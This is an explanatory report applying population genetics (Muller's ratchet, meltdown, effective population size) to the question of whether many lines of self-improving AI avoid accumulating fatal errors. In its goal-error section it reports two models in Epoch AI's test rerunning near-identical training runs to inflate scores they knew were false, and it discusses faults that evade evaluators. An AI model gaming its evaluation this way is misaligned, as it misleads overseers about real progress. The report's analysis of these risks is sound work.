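# Does Keeping Many Lines of Self-Improving AI Prevent the Build-Up of Fatal Errors?

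## The question: one line of self-improving AI or many

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs or trains its successor, which then designs or trains the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". These successive systems form a line, or lineage, in which each version builds or modifies the one after it.

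Small populations that reproduce asexually can accumulate harmful mutations until they die out, and larger populations are less prone to this. Some people infer from this that many separate lines of self-improving AI would be safer than one. Whether they are right depends on what sort of error builds up and how separate the lines are. It also depends on whether the main fear is that every line will fail or that some line will do great harm.

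Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, goes back to Good's text and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The answer varies. A successor may start from its predecessor's weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Or it may start from scratch and inherit only the training code, data and tests that its predecessor wrote. Either way, it can inherit faults in what its predecessor passes on.

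### How far the loop is closed

One turn of the loop consists of deciding what to change, writing the code and preparing the data, running the training, testing the result, and keeping or discarding it. The evaluator is the benchmark, program or person that determines whether the result is kept. In late 2026, people at the leading laboratories still decide what to change and what to keep, but AI systems do much of the work in between.

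Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In one research project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

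AI models' judgement about what to try next lags behind their other research skills. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the comparisons.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same division of labour. By mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher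 by March 2028. People at the company still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

One model has already trained another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training configurations, select processors and run Luna's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places no model in that family at the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

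All this help appears to make AI research faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI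 as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as a sign that the company has already crossed this threshold. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" it.

Faster research under human direction is still some way from a closed loop. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested the missing part more directly. Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access, and asked each to invent a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently published the existing technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and neither model had seen it.

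Fable 5 achieved no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique also slowed training. At equal running time, counting only the legitimate part of the work, the share was 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. The published method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they also fell short of its score. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. Their test covers a single innovation, so it gives little evidence of how often a model would succeed across many attempts in different areas. They expect scores to rise quickly.

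Sceptics expect self-improving AI to take longer. *RSI Is the New AGI* collects several of their replies to Anthropic, including Matthew Barnett's point that shortages of data and computing power are obstacles however good the code is. Wen (2026) surveys the research in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement. A line that improves itself without human involvement therefore remains a prospect, and evidence about how such lines decay has to come from systems that automate only part of the loop.

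### The claim and its biological vocabulary

The claim starts from a worry in Anthropic's essay that the rare misalignment in current models (behaviour at odds with their makers' intentions) could "compound as the models build their successors". When a faulty version writes code, data or tests for the next version, it passes on the fault, and the next version may add one of its own. Once these faults become too serious, a developer with only one line has no sound version from another line to fall back on.

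Several lines would supply that reserve. If each of five lines had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all five would be one in 100,000. Several lines would also make selection possible. An evaluator comparing five versions can notice that one has fallen behind and give its computing time to the descendants of a better one. A developer with a single slowly declining line can compare it only with its own past versions, and may have changed the tests since. This is the strongest form of the claim, but it depends heavily on the failures being independent, and models from different lines can share errors.

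An informal version appears in a reader's comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. The commenter imagines models that split into lineages, compete for computing time and recombine, while the weaker ones die out. "A single lineage might run into a ceiling or bottleneck", the commenter writes, whereas a diverse population probably contains some members with higher ceilings. This is a reason to expect the best line to improve further, but it leaves open whether fatal errors become rarer.

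The reserve of lines also addresses only one of the two fears. It makes it more likely that some line survives, but it doesn't prevent any line from doing harm, and each added line is another system that could do harm.

The vocabulary comes from genetics. A mutation is a change in the material that offspring inherit, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful. Fitness is the expected number of offspring that can themselves reproduce. Selection is the process by which fitter variants become more common. For AI, the closest counterpart of fitness is the share of resources that a version's descendants receive, much like the computing time in the Forethought comment. The counterpart of a bad mutation is a harmful change, meaning an inherited modification that makes a system less capable or corrupts its goals.

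Drift is change by luck alone. Suppose one organism in a population of ten carries a variant that doesn't affect fitness, and each of the ten organisms in the next generation inherits from a parent drawn at random. The probability that the variant vanishes in one generation is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If 100 organisms out of 1,000 carry it, the probability is 0.9<sup>1000</sup>, which is effectively zero. Luck matters more when fewer copies pass from one generation to the next. An AI developer introduces the same kind of drift by choosing between two versions based on a benchmark difference that is only noise.

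In asexual reproduction, an offspring inherits everything from one parent, including every harmful mutation. Sexual reproduction mixes material from two parents, and this recombination can produce an offspring with fewer harmful mutations than either parent. Without recombination, a small population can lose its least damaged members by chance and have no way to restore them. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes this process, which is called Muller's ratchet. If the damage also shrinks the population, the decay speeds up and becomes mutational meltdown. Most AI lines today look asexual because each model has one predecessor, although developers can also merge several trained models into one.

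### Three kinds of fatal error

"Fatal" can mean several things here, and the case for many lines is much better for some of them than for others.

A terminal failure occurs when a line reaches a version that can no longer produce a working successor. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built a very small example, in which a language model with about 1.2 million parameters writes out a program that trains a new model to write out the same program. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled twenty offspring programs in each. Of the sixty, 43 were exact copies and 17 contained random copying errors, all of them lethal. In one, the file name "offspring.model" had turned into "ox.tering.model", so the program saved the trained model under a name that the surrounding software did not look for. The lineage survived because Hintze continued each time from the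 first offspring that worked. Spare siblings within a single line therefore gave the protection that parallel lines are claimed to provide.

In capability loss, the line still runs but lacks knowledge or skills that its ancestors had. Hintze also had a larger, pretrained model teach a child from text that the parent generated. The child acquired an almost exact copy of the instructions for reproducing, but only part of the parent's other knowledge. Such losses compound. If each child kept 80% of what its parent knew and nothing restored the rest, the line would hold about a tenth of the original knowledge after ten generations, though it might still reproduce without trouble.

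A line with a goal error still works well, but towards something its makers did not intend. Epoch AI's test produced a small example. When Sol and Fable 5 struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would lift the score. Their transcripts show that both recognised the gain as false. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model in training). Epoch AI wanted a better method, but the models worked on raising the score. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Neither model was building its own successor, so the fault did not spread beyond the test. In a closed loop, the same habit could decide which successor survives.

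Some of these errors are easier for an evaluator to find than others. A terminal failure is obvious because it leaves no working successor. An evaluator finds a capability loss only by testing for the lost skill. A goal error can raise the score the evaluator relies on, in which case selection among several lines would favour the faulty one.

### Four things that "many lines" can mean

In the weakest sense, "many lines" means many copies of one model. A thousand copies of the same weight file protect against a lost disk or a burnt-out data centre, but they all carry the same inherited faults. They also give selection no variation to act on. Hintze points out that a model that makes perfect copies of its own file replicates without evolving.

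When a developer modifies one trained model in several directions, the resulting branches differ. A fault introduced after the split may stay in one branch, but any earlier fault is in all of them. Faults can also pass between branches after the split. When OpenAI had Sol run Luna's post-training, it created a route by which a fault in one model could reach the other. Counting product names would miss this connection.

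Developers build models independently when they train each one from scratch, with its own code and data. The one-in-100,000 figure holds only if the models are independent in this sense, but independence is a matter of degree. Two teams that share no files may still train on much of the same public text and use the same basic design.

Competing developers have separate evaluators, which one company can hardly arrange for itself, so a flaw that passes one company's tests may fail another's. Even so, the two models that padded their scores in Epoch AI's test came from rival companies. Within one company, an evaluator can stop a bad line and restart from a better one, but no company can retire a competitor's line, and customers and investors may reward the version that sells over the one that is sound. In its discussion of pauses, Anthropic adds that a developer that slows down for safety may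 simply let the least cautious one catch up.

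## Muller's ratchet and mutational meltdown: how small populations decay

In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out a weakness of asexual reproduction. *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* quotes Muller's statement that an asexual population can never get back to "a load of mutations smaller than that already existing" in its least loaded line. Felsenstein named this effect Muller's ratchet in 1974, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

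### How the ratchet turns

Suppose we sort the members of an asexual population by how many harmful mutations each one carries. The best class has none, the next class has one, and so on. In every generation, some offspring of the best class acquire a new mutation and drop into a lower class, and no offspring move into a higher one.

Selection maintains the best class because its members leave more surviving offspring than other individuals do. But in a small population this class may contain only a few individuals, and eventually, in some generation, none of them leaves an unmutated offspring. This loss is one click of the ratchet. Individuals with one mutation are now the best class, and they can be lost in the same way.

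After the ratchet clicks, every individual carries at least one harmful mutation. They don't necessarily all carry the same one, so recombination could still restore the lost class, but without recombination the loss is permanent.

Haigh (1978), in *The accumulation of deleterious genes in a population*, gave the process its standard mathematical form. In this model, the population has a fixed size N, and each newborn acquires an average of U new harmful mutations across its genome. Each mutation reduces fitness by a fraction s, so an individual with k mutations has fitness (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>. The model excludes beneficial mutations and reversals.

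In a very large population, mutation and selection reach a balance. Mutation raises the average number of mutations per individual by U each generation. Selection lowers it by roughly s times the variance in that number. At the balance the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the mean settles at U/s. The share of individuals with no mutations at all is then e<sup>−U/s</sup>, and the expected size of the least damaged class is

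n<sub>0</sub> = N × e<sup>−U/s</sup>

If U = 0.05, or one new harmful mutation in every twenty births, and s = 0.01, so that each mutation reduces fitness by 1%, then U/s is 5 and e<sup>−5</sup> is about 0.0067. A population of 1,000 has about 7 individuals in its best class. The expected number is less than one in any population under about 150.

| Population size | U = 0.02 | U = 0.05 | U = 0.10 |
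| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| 150 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 135 | 6.7 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 13,500 | 670 | 4.5 |

*Expected number of individuals in the least damaged class, for s = 0.01.*

If each AI line counts as one individual, going from one line to five raises the expected size of the best class from 0.007 to 0.03 in the middle column, which is still far too small to stop the ratchet. With five lines, the expected size reaches one only if U is less than about 1.6 times s. These values of U and s are illustrative, but the formula makes the expected size grow in proportion to population and fall exponentially as the mutation rate rises. Even a hundredfold increase in population would not offset a doubling of U from 0.05 to 0.10.

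The ratchet's speed is surprisingly hard to calculate. In *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, Baake and Gabriel roughly estimate the probability of a click in any generation as the probability that all N parents come from outside the best class. For the population of 1,000, this is about 0.0012, or one click in roughly 860 generations. The estimate is accurate only when the ratchet is very slow. A class of about seven individuals fluctuates a good deal around its expected size, so the clicks come sooner than the estimate predicts.

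Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, identify U/(s × log(NU)) as the quantity that matters most for the ratchet's behaviour. Population size, N, enters it only through the logarithm. In the worked example, halving this quantity would require either doubling s or increasing the population from 1,000 to 50,000.

### From ratchet to meltdown

The population in Haigh's model never dies out, because its size, N, stays fixed however unfit its members become. *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations* (Lynch, Burger and colleagues, 1993) removed that assumption. In its model, each adult produces R offspring, and an offspring with n mutations survives with probability (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>. If more survive than the environment can support, random deaths bring the number back to the carrying capacity, K. If fewer survive, the population shrinks.

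Decay then runs through three phases. A new asexual population starts out nearly uniform because all its members descend from one recent founder, so selection has few differences to act on and harmful mutations accumulate quickly. As individuals come to differ, selection removes more of these mutations, and accumulation slows to a steady pace. Throughout this ratchet phase, the population stays at its full size while its members become less fit.

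The meltdown begins when average survival falls to 1/R. Adults then leave fewer than one surviving offspring each, and the population starts to shrink. As it shrinks, it loses the variation that selection needs. Near the end, selection has almost no effect, and new mutations accumulate as fast as they arise.

The number of mutations at which this starts follows directly from the survival formula. Setting (1 − s)<sup>n</sup> equal to 1/R gives

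n = log(1/R) / log(1 − s)

With at most ten offspring per adult and s = 0.01, n is about 229. This is the number of mutations the average individual carries when the meltdown begins. The ratchet will have clicked slightly fewer times, because the average individual carries a few more mutations than the best class.

Lansch-Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, derive the same threshold to help estimate how long a virus takes to die out under antiviral drugs that raise its mutation rate, such as favipiravir and molnupiravir. In one of their simulated cases, individuals start with two offspring each, U is 1, s is 0.005 and the environment supports 1,000 individuals. Their formulas predict that the meltdown starts at about 138 mutations per individual. The population then falls from 1,000 to zero in about 53 generations.

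How much a larger population helps depends on the mutation rate. With one new harmful mutation per birth and s = 0.025, Lynch and colleagues found that increasing K from 32 to 2,048, a factor of 64, lengthened the time to extinction by only about half. When U is below 0.1 and the population is large enough for selection to outweigh drift, the time to extinction grows in proportion to K.

Five individuals are far outside that favourable range. When K times s is far below one, mutations accumulate at a rate of about U × (1 − Ks), which is barely less than U. With U = 0.05 and s = 0.01, the wait for 229 mutations is about 4,600 generations for a population of one and about 4,800 for a population of five. Lowering the mutation rate helps more than adding a few individuals. In one set of simulations by Lansch-Justen and colleagues, extinction time was inversely proportional to the mutation rate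 raised to the power 1.11, so halving the rate would more than double the time.

Keeping several lines as a reserve may add little time, because populations with the same mutation rate and the same loss of fitness per mutation die out at nearly the same time. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, the standard deviation of the extinction time was less than a tenth of the mean for all but the smallest populations. Lansch-Justen and colleagues also found little variation. If extinction times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, the last of five populations outlives the average by only about 12%.

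This happens even though the populations are independent. The one-in-100,000 chance of losing all five lines is calculated as if each failure were an isolated accident. In a ratchet, failure comes from hundreds of small accidents whose sum is predictable, so each population is very unlikely to fail early on and very likely to have failed by a certain date. Reserve lines with the same rate of damage would therefore fail at about the same time as the line they were meant to replace.

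Mutations with middling effects are the most dangerous. Very mild ones accumulate but do little harm, and severe ones disappear because their carriers leave few offspring. Lynch and colleagues estimate that the most dangerous mutations reduce fitness by around 10% or less, except in very small populations with high mutation rates. Lethal mutations cannot turn the ratchet because no offspring inherit them. The copying errors in Hintze's self-copying language model were lethal, so they could not accumulate. Lynch and colleagues suggest that mitochondria, the energy-producing structures in cells, have lasted about a billion years with almost no recombination because they are so fragile that a damaged one tends to fail outright instead of passing on a slight defect.

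### The error threshold needs no small population

A population can also decay without drift. In a model by the chemist Manfred Eigen, one genetic sequence of L sites reproduces 1 + s times as fast as every other. Each site has a probability p of changing when the sequence is copied, so a copy is perfect with probability (1 − p)<sup>L</sup>. If (1 + s) × (1 − p)<sup>L</sup> is less than one, the faster sequence makes up a smaller share of the population each generation, because its faster reproduction doesn't make up for the copies lost to mutation.

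The error threshold is the error rate above which a favored sequence disappears. It is about s/L per site, where s is the sequence's selective advantage and L is its number of sites. For a sequence of 10,000 sites with a 5% advantage, the threshold is about five in a million. This result applies to an infinitely large population. In Haigh's model, by contrast, an infinite population keeps its best class forever, and the ratchet turns only when a finite population loses that class by chance.

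A big enough population slows the ratchet, but beyond the error threshold no number of copies or lines would preserve the best version. Only more accurate copying, a shorter sequence or a larger advantage for that version can do so. Small populations reach the threshold at a somewhat lower mutation rate. Baake and Gabriel report simulations in which this reduction is roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the population size.

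Whether an error threshold exists depends on how fitness falls as errors add up. Eigen's standard example, in which one sequence is good and all the others are equally bad, has a threshold. If each further mutation instead reduces fitness by the same proportion, as in Haigh's model, the quality of the population declines gradually as the mutation rate rises, with no sudden loss. Baake and Gabriel doubt that Eigen's example fits whole genomes. The most direct evidence for a threshold comes from RNA viruses, which die out when experimenters use chemicals to raise their mutation rate beyond two or three times the natural rate. This fits an error threshold, but the measurements are too crude to show exactly how the population collapsed.

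### What happens to real clones

Biologists study how mutations accumulate by deliberately keeping populations tiny. They start each generation from one or a few individuals, so selection can remove little except the most severe damage. An experiment on cloned mice in Japan took this method close to its limit.

Sayaka Wakayama, Teruhiko Wakayama and their colleagues published *Limitations of serial cloning in mammals* in *Nature Communications* in March 2026. According to *When Genomes Fail*, an account by the biologist Joel Duff in The Natural Historian, they began the experiment in January 2005 with a single female mouse. They moved the nucleus of one of her cells into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, raised the clone for three months, and then cloned it. They repeated this for 58 generations, with more than 30,000 nuclear transfers.

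Each generation added about 70 new single-letter changes to the DNA and about 1.5 larger rearrangements. Cloning became easier until about generation 25, then the success rate fell steadily, reaching 0.6% by generation 57. By then the mice carried about 3,700 single-letter changes and had lost one of their two X chromosomes. Every mouse in generation 58 died within a day of birth.

Clones from generation 50 looked normal and lived as long as other mice, as Nature Asia's *Genetics* (2026) also reports. Nearly all the adult mice would have passed an inspection, even though the line was becoming less able to produce another generation.

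Having spare siblings in each generation did not save the line either. The team made more than 500 attempts per generation on average, and embryos with severe damage died before birth, so there was plenty of selection against lethal mutations. That selection didn't remove milder damage, because every clone inherited all the damage its parent had accumulated.

Mating restored much of the fertility the line had lost. Clones from generations 50 and 55 had only two or three pups per litter with normal males, compared with about ten for ordinary mice. When surviving offspring of the generation-55 clones mated, their litters averaged seven. The normal males had supplied undamaged versions of damaged genes, and the reshuffling of chromosomes gave some descendants more of these undamaged versions than others.

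The experiment is an imperfect test of Muller's theory because the clones and the controls differed in mutation rate as well as in how they reproduced. The control mice reproduced by brother-sister mating for more than 60 generations with no loss of fertility, but they gained only about 22 single-letter changes per generation, a third of the clones' rate. Le Page (2026), in *Cloning has an unexpected problem*, reports that the clones' extra mutations may come from the adult cells used as donors or from the transfer procedure itself, and that experts disagree. There was also no meltdown in the strict sense, because the experimenters chose the population size. The experiment does show that a single chain of copies can fail after a few dozen generations, and that it can look sound until shortly before it fails.

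Long-lived cultures of plant tissue also accumulate mutations. *Genome degradation in plant tissue culture* describes walnut embryos that researchers at the University of California, Davis, have multiplied without sex since 1995. Twelve subpopulations now descend from one original embryo. When the researchers sequenced some of these embryos, they found many more mutations than in shoots and trees of the same variety.

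Wild clones are harder for the theory to explain. The Amazon molly is a small fish whose females clone themselves, and all of them descend from one cross between two other species at least 100,000 years ago. Loewe and Lamatsch (2008), in *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, estimated that each fish acquires about 0.4 mutations of the dangerous middling size per generation. At that rate, the ratchet should have wiped out the species within a few thousand years. They called this mismatch a genomic decay paradox, but said it could disappear if the real mutation rate is lower or the species is younger.

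In *Gene conversion empowers natural selection in a clonal fish species* (2026), Ricemeyer, Schaefer and colleagues looked for the expected genetic decay by comparing the Amazon molly's genome with those of its two parent species, which still reproduce sexually. The molly had accumulated mutations faster, but its ratio of protein-altering mutations to those that leave proteins unchanged was no higher than in the sexual species. Selection had evidently kept removing harmful mutations.

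Their explanation is gene conversion, a process in which a stretch of DNA on one chromosome overwrites the matching stretch on its partner. If only one copy has a new mutation, conversion can either erase the mutation or spread it to both copies. Among 195,406 such events in 19 fish, conversion had restored the older version 10.6 times as often as it had spread the new one. Mutations likely to disable a gene were especially likely to disappear. Conversion recreates less damaged fish, and selection among many fish favours their descendants. The species needs both conversion and selection, because a large population alone would only slow the ratchet.

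Kočí, Röslein and colleagues (2020), in *No evidence for accumulation of deleterious mutations and fitness degradation*, also found no evidence of decay in other clonal fish of hybrid origin. Other organisms fit the theory better. Ricemeyer and colleagues note that bacteria living inside hosts have accumulated more protein-altering mutations than their free-living relatives. So the ratchet is real, but a species can survive for a very long time without ordinary sex if it has some means of repair.

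### What can stop the ratchet

Haigh's model leaves out everything that could undo damage. The simplest omission is back mutation, in which a second mutation at the same site restores the original. This is rare, because a genome has many sites to damage and only one specific change reverses each mutation. In a finite genome, back mutations would eventually halt the decline, because they become more frequent as more sites are damaged. But Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, point out that in animals like us this would not happen until each individual carried enough damage to kill it about a hundred times over.

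Each additional mutation may also reduce survival by a larger proportion than the last. In that case, selection against the worst individuals grows stronger as the population declines, and the ratchet can stop before the meltdown. Lynch and colleagues tested a version in which survival falls linearly with the number of mutations n, as 1 − sn. With U = 1 and s = 0.025, a population whose adults produce at least 109 offspring can avoid the meltdown. They doubted that this would save many real species, because some mutations are less harmful than others and the mildest would continue to accumulate.

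Occasional sex is a much more practical defence. Hodač, Klatt and colleagues (2019), in *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation*, studied buttercups that reproduce mostly by clonal seeds but sometimes by sexual ones. They used genetic markers to test offspring raised from three mother plants and found that, on average, about 6% had recombined. In their model, recombination at this rate takes 138 to 246 generations, depending on the strength of selection, to eliminate a harmful mutation that every plant carries. It also restores the least damaged class within a single generation. Without recombination, the ratchet would click once every 32 to 3,570 generations in a population of 1,000, depending on the published formula used.

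The 6% figure is uncertain because it rests on seven recombinant plants among 107, and one of the three mothers had no recombinant offspring. The general point that a little recombination helps is better supported. Earlier theory also found that it slows the ratchet considerably, and plants that have lost sex altogether, including some evening primroses, show signs of accumulating damage. Even a little exchange between lines therefore offers some protection, which five lines that never exchange anything would lack.

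Beneficial mutations can also stop the decline. They can compensate for harmful mutations without reversing them, and a single moderate improvement can offset several small defects. For any given supply of beneficial mutations, there is a critical population size above which gains outpace losses and fitness rises. Below that size, fitness falls.

Mawass and colleagues used this balance to ask why small populations decline. One reason is the familiar meltdown, in which drift lets harmful mutations spread. The other, which they call mutational drought, is that fewer individuals produce fewer beneficial mutations. Both reinforce themselves, because a population that becomes less fit also becomes smaller. To compare them, they calculated how much a slight fall in population size near the critical point would reduce the gains from beneficial mutations and increase the losses from harmful ones.

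The paper's main example has two new harmful mutations per birth and a thousand harmful mutations for every beneficial one. The critical size is about 3,700 individuals. In a stable environment, the effect of drought is 85% as large as the effect of meltdown, or 92% when the simulation includes mutations interfering with each other's spread. Meltdown therefore has a slightly larger effect, contrary to what the title suggests. Drought has the larger effect when the environment is changing, even slowly. In the same example, a loss of 10% of fitness over about 20,000 generations is enough.

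These populations reproduce sexually, and the mutation effects come mostly from human data, so the percentages don't apply to clones. But the argument includes a benefit of large populations that Haigh's model leaves out. More individuals mean more chances for improvement, whether or not there are enough of them to preserve the least damaged class. This is a better reason than the ratchet to keep many lines, provided that each line tries something different and useful changes can spread.

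Dividing a population into separate groups could help or harm it. Mawass and colleagues cite a model in which fragmented populations are more vulnerable to accumulating damage than a single well-mixed population of the same size. They also cite an experiment in which fragmentation improved adaptation in bacteria. The bacteria apparently faced a fitness landscape with many peaks, where a well-mixed population can settle too soon on a low one. Separate groups can explore several peaks, but drift is stronger in each group because it is smaller.

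## Effective population size: how many lines really count

The calculations so far have used the number of members as the population size. That works only if the number stays constant and every member has the same chance of leaving offspring. Few populations meet both conditions, so geneticists use the effective population size, which Sewall Wright introduced in 1931. It is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one, and it is usually smaller than the actual number of members.

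### Why the head count is too high

One measure of drift is how often two newborns have the same parent. In an idealised asexual population of N members, each newborn's parent is a random draw from all N, so two newborns share a parent with probability 1/N. If two newborns in a real population share a parent a third of the time, its effective size is 3, even if it has hundreds of members.

The effective size falls when some models produce more successors than others. Suppose a developer has ten models and builds five successors from each of the best two. Each successor shares a parent with four of the other nine, so the chance that two randomly chosen successors share a parent is 4/9. The effective size for that generation is the inverse of that, 2.25. Wild populations show the same effect. Richard Frankham's 1995 survey of 102 species, mostly wild animals and plants, put the effective size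 at about a tenth of the head count, after allowing for unequal families, uneven sex ratios and changes in population size.

Changes in number matter because a single small generation can undo several large ones. If a population has 10, 10, 1 and 10 members in four successive generations, the probability of a shared parent is 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 0.1, which averages 0.325. The effective size over the whole period is one divided by that average:

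N<sub>e</sub> = 4 / (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/1 + 1/10) ≈ 3.1

This is the harmonic mean of the four sizes. Their ordinary average is 7.75.

An AI developer causes the same drop to one by testing ten models, picking the best and restarting all ten lines from it. Ten systems run before and after the restart, but every later version descends from a single model. A developer who does this every fourth generation has an effective size of about 3.1, and one who does it every generation has an effective size of 1. Just after a restart, even 3.1 is too high, because a single asexual survivor leaves no variation until new changes arise.

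The comparison with a natural bottleneck is imperfect because chance often decides what survives one, whereas here the evaluator decides. The survivor is therefore probably better at whatever the evaluator measures, but its successors in all ten lines also inherit everything the evaluator did not measure, including any hidden faults.

A developer could instead build exactly one successor from each model. No two successors would then share a parent, so no line would disappear by drift, but there would also be no selection between lines. In genetic terms, the lines would be ten populations of one, and any harmful change that got past a line's own evaluator would become permanent in that line.

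### The drift barrier

A mutation becomes fixed when every member of the population carries it. Consider a haploid population, in which each individual has one copy of each gene, much as a model has one set of weights. If a new mutation lowers fitness by a fraction s, its probability of becoming fixed is approximately

P = (e<sup>2s</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>2Ns</sup> − 1)

where N is the effective size, taken here to equal the head count. As s approaches zero, P approaches 1/N, the probability for a neutral mutation, which neither helps nor harms.

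| Effective size | Neutral mutation | Cost of 1% | Cost of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 5 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 in 100 billion | effectively zero |

*Probability that a single new mutation becomes fixed.*

A mutation that reduces fitness by 1% is almost as likely to become fixed as a neutral one in a population of ten, but has practically no chance in a population of a thousand. Although the larger population produces a hundred times as many such mutations, each one is about two billion times less likely to become fixed.

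Selection has almost no effect on mutations that reduce fitness by much less than 1/N<sub>e</sub>, where N<sub>e</sub> is the effective population size. A mutation that reduces fitness by 1/N<sub>e</sub> becomes fixed about 31% as often as a neutral one, and a mutation with a tenth of that effect about 90% as often. The geneticist Michael Lynch called this limit the drift barrier. It applies to improvements too, since a population cannot reliably keep gains that are too small for selection to act on.

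For the population with an effective size of 3.1, the barrier is at a fitness reduction of about 32%. A change that reduces fitness by 3% would become fixed about nine-tenths as often as a neutral one. Noise in a developer's tests would make slightly harmful changes even harder to remove.

The barrier does not explain every difference between large and small populations. Charles Traverse and Howard Ochman expected two species of bacteria with small populations that live inside insects to make more errors than *E. coli* when copying DNA into RNA, but in 2016 they found nearly equal error rates.

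The formula also treats each mutation in isolation. In an asexual population, the genome is inherited whole, so a mutation's survival depends on everything else in its genome. In Haigh's model, most long-term descendants come from the least damaged class, which had only about seven members in the earlier example of 1,000 individuals. Over long periods, such a population can drift more like a population of seven than one of 1,000.

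### Counting lines that fail together

Effective population size measures how quickly chance changes a population's makeup. A developer who keeps several lines as a reserve also needs to know how likely those lines are to fail together, and statisticians have a different effective number for that.

Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two lines. It is 0 if an error in one line says nothing about errors in the other, and 1 if the two always err together. When N lines have equally variable errors, the variance of their average error is (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times the variance for a single line. If the lines were independent, the factor would be 1/N. So N correlated lines carry as much information as this many independent ones:

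N<sub>eff</sub> = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten lines with a correlation of r = 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent lines. Adding lines soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

| Lines | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

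*Effective number of independent lines.*

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of AI models that judge other models' answers. The formula assumes that every pair of lines has the same correlation, so a single average can hide a group of lines that nearly always fail together.

The effective number can be close to one when the same model is consulted repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the most self-consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

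The effective number describes how precise an average is. It does not give the chance that at least one line still has something the others have lost. For that, Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, offers a separate formula. Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, considers N parent models that each hold some item of knowledge with probability q, where ρ is the correlation between their holdings. The probability that at least one parent holds the item is

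ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>)

The formula fits a simple model. With probability ρ, the parents are all alike, and either all hold the item (with probability q) or all lack it. Otherwise, each parent holds it independently with probability q, so the probability that none of them holds it is (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>.

| Probability that each parent holds the item | Five parents, independent | Five parents, ρ = 0.6 | Unlimited parents, ρ = 0.6 |
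| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
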